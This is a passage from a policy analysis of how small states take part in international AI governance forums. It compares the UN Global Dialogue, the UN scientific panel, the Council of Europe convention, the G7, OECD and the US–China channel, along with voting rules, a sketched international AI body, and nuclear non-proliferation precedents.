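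Supporters of wide participation reply that a narrow agreement would lack compliance and trust. Countries outside it might host data centres for companies that want to avoid its rules, or buy smuggled chips. They would also have to take the members' word that a restriction is about safety. Some can join another organisation instead. *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Pakistan might well have joined anyway, given its ties to China, but its membership shows that excluded countries don't have to wait for the United States to invite them.

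A negotiation can also start with a few countries and add others later. About two dozen countries signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India joined only after the richer members agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for alternatives. The small first group made a quick start possible, but the agreement could not succeed without the others, which got better terms by staying out at first. Tuvalu could not have won better terms this way, because its refusal to join would have made no measurable difference to the ozone layer.

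### A seat, a vote or consultation?

The four arguments justify different things, and each depends on the rule under negotiation:

| Argument | Consultation | Seat | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country are affected | For any substantial effect | For serious risks the country cannot avoid | Not by itself |
| States are legally equal | For rules meant to apply to all states | Where the rules would bind the country | On those rules, or at least the right to refuse them |
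| The country knows of local harms | Yes | If negotiators would otherwise ignore the evidence | No |
| Participants comply better | If this alone secures cooperation | If the rule needs the country's help | If it would not help otherwise |

An agreement could have two parts. In the first, the United States and China would promise to keep developers from releasing a model until it passes certain safety tests. In the second, every member would promise to report serious AI incidents within three days.

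Barbados has a good claim to a seat when negotiators write the first part, because a model that fails could damage its banks and hospitals, and the country may know of failures that the tests would miss. It has no comparable claim to a vote on that part, since it would not have to carry out the tests and its 300,000 people are a tiny fraction of those at risk. India would have a stronger claim to a vote because it would represent over a sixth of humanity. On the second part, Barbados can insist on a vote, or at least refuse to sign, because its own officials would have to meet the deadline.

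## Who takes part in international AI negotiations now?

Barbados has a right to attend one worldwide forum on AI governance, the UN's Global Dialogue, but countries do not negotiate agreements there. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, produced the first binding treaty on AI, and the United States and China discuss AI incidents bilaterally. The value of taking part in a forum depends on who may attend, who drafts the text, how decisions are made and whether the result is binding.

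| Forum | Who may attend | Who drafts | How it decides | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, UN observers, and accredited companies, universities and civil-society groups | Two co-chairs, in their own name | It takes no decisions | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | The experts | The panel sets its own working methods | No |
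| Council of Europe convention | 46 European member states, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | Government negotiators | Consensus on the text, then each state decides whether to ratify | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| G7 | Seven large economies, the EU and the host's guests | Officials of the members, led by that year's host | Consensus | No |
| OECD | 38 member countries, and some others by invitation | Experts, staff and member governments | Consensus of the members | No, in the case of its AI principles |
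| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | The host, after consulting others | Each government decides whether to sign | No |
| US–China channel | The two governments | The two governments | Both have to agree | Political promises only, as far as is publicly known |

### The first Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, agreed in September 2024, UN members promised to create the Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led months of talks on its terms. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted help with skills and computing. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said it had shown "considerable flexibility". The EU cared more about keeping the related scientific panel independent and giving companies and civil society a place in the Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the resolution setting those terms by consensus on 26 August 2025, according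 to the UN record of the meeting.

The Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. After eight months of consultations and written submissions, they opened the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It lasted two days and had twelve official sessions, with speeches by governments, a presentation by the scientific panel and discussions on four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. A government and a non-governmental participant jointly chaired each discussion.

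Up to two of these discussions ran at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to miss some of them. The UN says it designed the programme with smaller delegations in mind. It also arranged travel support for selected participants from developing countries, and lists four contributors: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's list of questions and answers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same figures, and a second UN page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, although it links to the UN's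 list as its source. Its higher figures may come from an earlier version of that page or from registrations, which often exceed attendance. Some accounts say that all 193 UN members took part, but while all were invited, at least 30 sent no delegation.

The United States skipped the launch but took part in Geneva. According to Brookings, it sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

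The governments' statements had little in common. According to the post on EJIL: Talk!, those of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not refer to human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human-rights law. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules, but few suggested where governments should deal with AI that threatens peace or security. The post considers real commitments more likely on access to AI technology, which came up repeatedly.

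The Dialogue ended with an 18-page summary in which the chairs, López and Tammsaar, recorded what they had heard. They released it on 8 September. Unlike a negotiated agreement, the summary did not need governments' consent and does not commit them to anything. The UN says it chose this format so that every country could participate on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation.

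The summary lists four "areas of emerging convergence": AI has great promise if its risks are considered too, wide gaps in computing and skills persist, governments must protect human rights and especially children, and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these would require a developer to change a model. The meeting also produced voluntary initiatives, including a pledge on child safety and a network for sharing expertise, and the UN counts more than 350 commitments and projects on a related website. Some of these may help a small country use AI well (level 1), but they are promises by the participants rather than results of bargaining.

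Chairing gives a small state some influence over the process, because its ambassador consults every group, arranges the agenda and chooses the wording of the summary. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. But a chair who pushes their own government's demands soon loses the other participants' trust, so the post is more useful for shaping the discussion than for winning concessions.

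A small state will again co-chair the Dialogue at its second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and South Korea as chairs. Counting the two countries that led the original talks, small states have filled four of the six leading posts. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the new chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The UN describes the Dialogue as annual, but participants at a Brookings meeting noted that the Assembly had so far mandated only one more session.

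### The UN scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. The panel is meant to give every government the same evidence, including those that could not afford a similar review themselves.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places on the UN's AI panel. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency ITU and its cultural agency UNESCO reviewed them, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and from all five of the UN's regional groups.

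Although the panel is regionally balanced, most countries have no national on it. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominees each from Germany and the United States, so the nominees come from at most 38 countries, leaving at least 155 UN members without one. The small states with a nominee include Latvia, Singapore and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

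In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links to Russian state institutions (the UN record of the meeting).

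In this vote, Saint Kitts and Nevis's vote counted as much as that of the United States, which could not stop the appointments. But a member can lose its vote under the UN Charter if it falls two years behind with its contributions. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Togo and Ghana had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and don't take instructions from a government, so the expert from Saint Kitts and Nevis cannot negotiate or accept obligations on that country's behalf. Members are independent because readers would have less reason to trust an assessment that governments had edited to suit themselves. By contrast, government delegates to the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, approve the summary of each main report line by line. A small island state can use that process to defend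 a sentence about sea levels, but an oil exporter can also use it to try to weaken the sentence.

The AI panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

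The panel first met online. It met again in Barbados in November, alongside the AI safety summit that Guterres and Mottley co-chaired. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) calls this the panel's second meeting. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that organisers expected about 150 participants at the summit, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

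At the Bridgetown summit, which was also not a negotiation, Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The UN's envoy for digital technologies said that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the proposal will depend on his successor and on governments willing to draft it.

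### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the countries that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and private companies that act for them. Each country can choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. The convention places duties on governments, so it would affect a frontier developer only through national law.

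Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Five are Latin American, and none is African. No Caribbean or Pacific island state took part, and neither did China or India. Some of the absent governments may never have asked to join, so their absence doesn't prove that the Council turned them away.

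Small European states were much better represented. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Monaco and San Marino could negotiate because they were already members, although together they have only about a million people. San Marino and Andorra were among the first to sign, on the same day as the United States and the EU. Costa Rica, Israel, Uruguay and the Holy See also took part, so a small population alone did not keep a country out.

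Barbados could still join the Council of Europe's convention, but only on terms that others wrote. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite a state that did not take part in the drafting, if every party agrees. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. CSIS counts the American role in the convention among the Biden-era policies that the second Trump administration seems to have abandoned.

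### The G7, the OECD and the AI summits

A small state can attend a G7 summit only if the host invites it. For the June 2026 summit, France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, none of them small. It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, who discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders at a lunch where most of the world's governments were not represented.

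The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a framework for reporting publicly on how they follow it. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Brookings noted that the leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process. Other governments can declare support for the process, but only after the G7 has written the rules.

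The OECD is a better forum for small states that are rich enough to belong to it. Nearly half of its 38 members have roughly ten million people or fewer, including Estonia, Iceland, Costa Rica and New Zealand. It works by consensus, so each of them can in principle hold up a text. Its 2019 AI principles, revised in 2024, are not legally binding, but the EU and other lawmakers have borrowed its definition of an AI system. No African or Caribbean island state is a member, and all existing members must agree to admit a new one. Outsiders can adopt the principles without joining, as Singapore and Malta have done.

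The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have no permanent membership. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Ireland, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were the only small states to sign. Three African countries signed, but no Caribbean or Pacific island state did.

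The host of an AI summit has a great deal of control, since it draws up the guest list, sets the theme and circulates the draft declaration, but it cannot make anyone sign. China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but the United States refused, even though the text was not binding. Switzerland will be the first small state to host a summit when the next one is held in Geneva in June 2027.

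### The US–China channel

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council is the UN body that can impose duties on all members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

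China and the United States were already discussing AI privately. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said they had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their latest trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. China calls it the China–US AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

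The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid and the victim had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Its value depends on details neither side has published. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, an automated break-in and a market crash might each need different officials.

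Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

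Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could affect level 4 (how developers train, test and release their models), because the two governments can regulate nearly all frontier developers. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue, so it isn't clear whether the exchange took place.

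Other countries have no role in this. If an agent that attacked an American network also damaged a bank in Barbados, the published terms would not require Washington or Beijing to tell the Barbadian government. Barbados would still benefit if the channel prevented a crisis between the two powers, but it could not ask for its own risks to go on the agenda.

### The 118 countries outside every initiative in 2024

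*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN advisory body that proposed the Dialogue, counted how many countries took part in seven major earlier initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven G7 countries took part in all of them. Another 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members, took part in none, and most of these were in the global South.

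The Dialogue has since allowed more governments to take part in international AI discussions. With 163 delegations in Geneva, at least 85 or so of those 118 countries must have attended, even if every absent government came from that group. But the 2024 count covered countries that had endorsed a text or helped to draft one, and governments at the Dialogue were not asked to do either. The G7's membership has not changed, and the convention was drafted without African governments.

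Some small states are represented in newer bodies. In July 2026 Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 members. Leaders from Estonia, Iceland, Namibia, Singapore and Togo belong to it, along with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission gives these leaders regular contact with frontier developers, but its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline rather than how companies test their models.

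China and the United States have also organised their own groups. At a conference in Shanghai in July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the organisation as more for show than a source of clear commitments. They had similar doubts about what the American-led Pax Silica initiative offers its members, many of which want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, including Costa Rica and El Salvador, two of the small states that had led the work on the UN Dialogue.

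## How could small countries secure seats that carry weight?

The weight of a seat depends on how an organisation shares out seats and counts votes, on whether a small delegation can keep up with the work, and on whether the host states accept the result. Organisations outside AI have found seven main ways to include small countries, each with a typical weakness.

### Seven ways to include small countries

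Under universal membership, every country has a seat. The UN General Assembly works this way, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) comes close, with more than 160 members. Serious bargaining in such large groups tends to move to smaller meetings. At the WTO, these are often "Green Room" meetings, where the director-general brings together a few dozen delegations to look for a compromise. *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations* (Corbett, Xu and Weller, 2018) reports that a group of small and vulnerable economies often takes part. The WTO decides by consensus, so even a country as small as Barbados could in principle block an agreement, but a country that does this alone comes under heavy pressure from the other members.

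Elected seats rotate among members. The General Assembly elects ten of the Security Council's fifteen members for two-year terms, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, with about 100,000 people, served in 2020 and 2021. More than fifty UN members have never served. If the 108 countries in the Forum of Small States took turns in four two-year seats, each would serve one term every 54 years. Foloppe's *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (2025), a Geneva master's thesis, notes that small missions also hesitate to stand for such posts because they lack the staff for the extra work.

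Some boards reserve seats for a region or a type of country. The Green Climate Fund reserves one of its 24 seats for small island developing states, and the UN's newer fund for climate losses reserves two of 26. Reserved seats guarantee island states a place on the board, but one or two people then speak for nearly forty countries. The category also excludes other small countries, such as Estonia and Rwanda, and groups Singapore with Tuvalu, though the two have little in common.

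In a constituency, a group of countries shares one seat. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has 191 members and 25 directors, and the World Bank has a similar board. The largest contributors, such as the United States, Japan and China, each have their own director. Barbados shares one with Canada, Ireland and other Caribbean countries. Votes depend mainly on each country's financial contribution, so Canada holds most of the group's votes, and the director has usually been Canadian. A director cannot split the group's votes, so Barbados's votes go the way the director decides even if Barbados disagrees. Estonia does better in a group of eight Nordic and Baltic countries that take turns providing the director.

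A regional bloc can appoint a joint negotiator, as the EU does for trade. Caribbean governments set up a joint team of trade negotiators in 1997, and it negotiated an agreement with the EU that most of the governments signed in October 2008. No island could have assembled the same specialists alone. But a joint position has to suit every member. Guyana's president objected to the terms, and the country signed a few days after most of the others. Foloppe warns that small missions in a bloc may have to defend interests that are not their own.

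Small states are well suited to chairing negotiations because larger states find them less threatening and expect them to consult more widely, according to Lupel and colleagues. Namibia, with about 2.5 million people, co-led the talks on the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future, and Jamaica has chaired the WTO's fisheries negotiations. A chair's influence lasts only as long as the appointment. Hosting gives a country similar control over the agenda, but the host also has to pay for the venue and security.

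Observers may listen, and sometimes speak, but they do not take part in decisions. Singapore, an observer at the Arctic Council since 2013, can attend meetings and contribute to projects on subjects such as shipping, but only the eight Arctic states decide. Observer status is easy to grant because members give up so little power, and for the same reason they can ignore an observer's objections.

### What the votes add up to

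The General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority and important ones, such as peace and security or the budget, by two thirds. If all 193 members vote, a simple majority is 97 and two thirds is 129. The 108 members of the Forum of Small States could pass an ordinary resolution on their own. They would be 21 votes short of passing a resolution on an important question, but they could block one, since 65 votes against are enough.

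The Assembly counts only members that vote yes or no, so absences and abstentions lower these thresholds. When it approved the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, a two-thirds majority required only 80 votes. If at least 31 countries outside the Forum abstained or stayed away, at most 162 votes would be cast, and the Forum's 108 members could pass even an important resolution alone by voting together.

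The EU tries to balance states against population in its voting rules. Most laws need the support of at least 55 percent of members, which means 15 of the 27, and those members must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Fifteen members have ten million people or fewer. Together they are enough to meet the first requirement, but they have only about 14 percent of the population, so they cannot pass a law if the larger members oppose it. They can block a law if they all vote against it, because only 12 members remain to support it.

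The table applies these rules to a world organisation with 193 members. At a generous average of ten million people each, the Forum's members would together have about 13 percent of the world's population.

| Voting rule | Needed to pass | The Forum's share | Could the Forum pass a decision alone? | Could it block one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, simple majority | 97 votes | 108 votes | Yes | Yes |
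| One state, one vote, two thirds | 129 votes | 108 votes | No | Yes |
| Double majority | 107 states with 65 percent of the population | 108 states, about 13 percent | No | Yes |
| 25 seats in proportion to the number of states, two thirds | 17 seats | 14 seats | No | Yes |
| 25 seats in proportion to population, two thirds | 17 seats | About 3 seats | No | No |

A double majority would therefore protect small states well, but the United States would be hard to persuade. It has about 4 percent of the world's population, so it could block almost nothing on the basis of population. India and China together have roughly 35 percent and could block almost any measure with a little support from other countries. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 percent of the votes and it holds about 16.5 percent.

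All these figures assume that the Forum votes together, which it was not set up to do. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes the Forum as "informal and non-ideological". Its members include close American allies and countries that depend on Chinese loans. According to Lupel and colleagues, 55 small states agreed on a written statement during the talks on the Pact for the Future. That took real effort across several regions, but 55 votes would still be ten short of a blocking third. The statement also dealt with broad principles of international law, which small states find easier to agree on than AI.

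### When a host state stays outside

Winning a vote in the General Assembly does not oblige the losing states to change their policies. The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own budget and appointments, but on most other subjects it can only recommend. A large majority can adopt a treaty text, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017, for example, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

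If 129 governments adopted a treaty requiring outside tests before the release of a frontier model, and the United States refused to sign, the members could still keep untested models off their own markets. But as with a national rule, an American developer would comply only if those markets were worth more to it than the cost of testing. They might be if the 129 included the EU, India and Japan.

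Small countries would have more bargaining power if the organisation controlled something that host states or their companies want. It could offer a single approval that all members accept, which would save developers from repeating tests in dozens of countries. It could also offer access to members' reports of AI incidents, since a failure in Barbados may be an early sign of one in Texas. A host state that left would lose these benefits, which would give a small country's vote some value to the host state, though less than control of a large market would.

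### Keeping up with the talks

A vote is also of little use to a delegation that has not read the text, and adequate participation takes people, time and money. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the foreign minister of DR Congo said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)).

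The usual measure of a country's ability to take part is its number of diplomats, which doesn't follow population closely. Foloppe counts 11 diplomats in Qatar's mission to the UN in Geneva and four in the Central African Republic's, though the Central African Republic has more people. *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?* (Vlcek 2023), which covers delegations from 1993 to 2016, contrasts members' equal votes with their very unequal ability to take part.

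*How Many at the Table?* cites small island states that chose to send large delegations to climate talks because the subject was vital to them. A small delegation at an AI meeting could therefore mean that the government lacks staff or that it has other priorities.

Meetings often overlap. A single General Assembly committee can have three to five negotiations running at once, so a mission with one person on that committee misses most of them. Small missions therefore concentrate on a few subjects. The International Peace Institute's Global Observatory argues that this often helps them succeed on the issues they choose. AI is a difficult subject for a small mission to cover because one official may have to handle model testing, chip exports, copyright and military use.

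Language is another obstacle. Foloppe reports that organisers often provide no interpretation for debates or translation of draft resolutions, which puts diplomats who did not study in English at a disadvantage. Many officials also have little direct experience of the technology. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no major data centre for AI work.

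The political scientist Diana Panke has studied how small states fare in the EU, at UN conferences, in WTO disputes and in the talks that created the International Criminal Court. She finds that they are most likely to have unusual influence when they are selective about the negotiations they enter, and when decisions require either unanimity or a majority with one vote per state. This supports small countries' preference for formal organisations over informal clubs. In a study of 100 security negotiations, Panke also found that some countries stated positions very often while others said nothing. However, speaking often does not necessarily bring results, and a country may be silent because its allies are already making its case.

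Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI talks. The UN's attendance figures for the Global Dialogue don't show how many delegations had only one member or never spoke. A better record would list each country's delegates, the sessions they attended, the wording they proposed and whether it appeared in the final text.

### Remedies already in use

Paying for travel is the simplest remedy. The UN gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij point out, so the meeting depends on donations and existing staff. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes efforts to raise travel money for "a limited number of eligible candidates" from developing countries. The fund had $8.6 million in total commitments in March 2026, but that money must also cover its work on digital public infrastructure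 and open-source software, and donors can stop giving at any time.

Organising meetings better costs less than paying for delegates' flights. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a letter in which 32 civil-society organisations asked for background papers at least seven working days before a meeting, help with visas and a way to take part over a slow internet connection. They were asking mainly for themselves, but a mission with two diplomats has the same needs. Camelli and de Mooij propose postponing detailed drafting until experts have prepared technical notes, because many missions could not cope with negotiating everything at once.

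Countries can also share advisers. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law opened in Geneva in 2001 to give developing countries legal advice on trade rules, and it has supported them in dozens of disputes. An equivalent for AI could employ engineers who explain to any small delegation what a proposed test would detect. The Commonwealth runs shared offices in New York and Geneva, where small members can keep a diplomatic mission at lower cost. A shared office can keep a negotiator in the city where the talks take place, although it doesn't give a country more negotiators.

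Small countries could go further by pooling their delegations. Five island states could each send one person and divide the sessions so that somebody attended every one. They would have to trust each other's notes and agree in advance which points a colleague could concede. A government can also add outsiders, such as academics or campaigners, to its delegation. Klock and Castro (2022) study this strategy at environmental negotiations, along with sending more experienced negotiators and keeping the same people from one meeting to the next. An outside expert adds knowledge quickly, but may have a different agenda from the government or depend on a donor who does.

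Keeping the same diplomats in post has worked well for some small states. Ambassadors from countries such as Germany and the United States usually change posts every two to four years, while Liechtenstein's has served at the UN for more than twenty. According to Lehigh University's account of research by Sabrina Arias, one of its political scientists, a long-serving ambassador knows more people, understands the subjects better and has mastered the rules of procedure. Training courses can teach some of the rules, but they cannot replace twenty years of contacts. A veteran ambassador also does not make up for missing technical staff, since Foloppe reports that larger delegations tend to have a higher proportion of experienced members overall.

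Foloppe proposes that small delegations use AI to read and summarise documents. The diplomats and studies in the thesis suggest that this could save time if the tools are reliable and protect confidential data. But larger delegations could use the same tools with more money and staff, so the gap might widen. When the negotiations are about AI, a delegation that enters its position into a commercial chatbot may also be giving it to a company with an interest in the outcome.

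### The Digital Forum of Small States

Singapore started a digital branch of the Forum of Small States in October 2022 so that digital policy officials could compare their experiences. When Singapore then asked members what made AI difficult for them, they named money, small domestic markets, access to data and a shortage of experts. They also worried that international discussions of AI rules might not sufficiently consider their circumstances.

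Singapore worked with Rwanda to turn the replies into the *AI Playbook for Small States*, published in September 2024. Twenty-four countries, from Estonia and New Zealand to Lesotho and Timor-Leste, are credited with comments and contributions. Most of the playbook is advice and examples for use at home (level 1). It describes, for instance, how Estonia trains 10 percent of its public employees each year, and how Singapore has trained people for technology jobs. Copying a programme that has already run elsewhere is useful for a ministry with three people working on AI.

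IMDA also presents the network as a way for small states to "amplify our collective voice" internationally. The Playbook offers little evidence of this so far, as it contains no joint demand about how developers should test models and no agreed negotiating position. But the network does bring together the officials who would have to write these, and they are often better informed about AI than their countries' UN diplomats.

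### Does the UN's AI capacity fund have any money?

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a Global Fund on AI to help countries that lack computing, data and skills. Governments did not create the fund. Instead, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the secretary-general for "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the recommendation into account. The UN then published a report on the options for the General Assembly to consider.

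Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes options including bonds repaid from donors' future pledges, contributions in digital assets and joint financing with development banks. Creditors could also forgive a country's debt if it spent the money on AI skills instead. Donors could make each further grant payment only after a government reached an agreed target. This would reassure donors but favour governments that can already manage projects and measure their results.

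In February 2026 Guterres told the summit in New Delhi that the fund should have $3 billion (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026)). No government or company appears to have publicly pledged anything towards it since, so the proposed fund seems to have a list of possible sources but no money. The Digital Cooperation Fund is separate, and its $8.6 million is about 0.3 percent of the target. Even if the full $3 billion were raised, the proposed fund would mainly pay for computing and training at home, and a small country would still need separate support to send people to negotiations.

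### A possible design for an international AI body

A workable body would have to give small states a reliable voice without letting any minority block an urgent decision. One illustrative design has an assembly of all members, a board of 25 and a technical staff that investigates incidents.

Each country would have one vote in the assembly, which would approve the budget and elect most of the board. The United States and China would have one board seat each, the Forum's 108 members would share eight, and the remaining 83 countries would share fifteen. Ordinary decisions would need 17 of the board's 25 votes. Blocking a proposal would therefore take nine votes, so small states would need at least one ally. The two host states could not block a proposal by themselves, but a rule on how developers train or test models would bind a host state only after that state accepted it. Without that protection,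 neither would be likely to join.

Urgent decisions would take effect without a board vote. If the technical staff found that an AI agent was breaking into banks in several countries, the staff's director could immediately warn every member and recommend that they suspend access to the model. The warning would last 30 days unless 17 board members voted to cancel it, and the board could extend it with 13 votes. The small states could not cancel a warning alone, and the other 17 board members could override their objections and cancel it only if all 17 agreed. The WTO uses a stronger version of this rule for trade disputes, where members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it. When they joined, host states would also promise to obtain answers from a developer within 24 hours, since the staff could not investigate without them.

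Each small-state seat would rotate among the countries in its group. Unlike at the IMF, the director could split the group's votes when members disagreed, so an objection from Barbados would count even if its neighbours voted the other way.

The running costs would be modest, at about $10.2 million a year. Five advisers for each of the eight small-state groups, at $200,000 each, would cost $8 million. Sending two delegates from each of the 108 countries to two meetings a year, at $5,000 a trip, would add about $2.2 million. Donors had committed less than the combined amount to the Digital Cooperation Fund by March 2026, so compulsory membership fees would be safer than donations.

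The political drawbacks are greater. Small states would have 32 percent of the board seats with at most about 13 percent of the world's people, and India could reasonably object. Each of their seats would cover 13 or 14 countries, so with three-year terms a country would provide the director only about once in 40 years. A false alarm could drive away many of a developer's customers before the board corrected it, and the developer's host state might then stop cooperating. If the United States refused to join, the body could still warn its members and coordinate what they buy, but it would have to investigate American models without the developers' records.

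## Have initiatives led by small countries changed what great powers do?

Small countries have previously proposed rules for things that mainly the great powers could control, such as nuclear weapons and deep-sea mining. Some proposals became treaties that most great powers joined, usually after years of changes. Another became a treaty that every nuclear-armed state has refused to sign. In September 2026, Finland and Norway made a similar proposal for frontier AI.

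### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In 1958, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to look at how to stop more countries from getting them. Ireland had fewer than three million people and belonged to no military alliance. When delegates voted on one paragraph of his draft, 37 supported it and 44 abstained, so he withdrew the text and tried again the next year.

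The main difficulty was NATO. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and was considering sharing control of some, while the Soviet Union wanted above all to keep them away from West Germany. The Soviet Union abstained on Aiken's 1959 resolution and the United States abstained on his 1960 one. In 1961 he found wording both could accept. Nuclear states would promise not to hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States could still station weapons in Europe if it kept control of them. The Assembly adopted this text, Resolution 1665, unanimously.

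Articles I and II of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty contain much the same exchange of promises. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty, after China's first nuclear test in 1964 had made the danger more urgent. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the result as collusion between the superpowers. If that is right, the two would probably have reached a similar deal without Ireland. Aiken's most plausible contribution was a formula that countries without the bomb had already approved.

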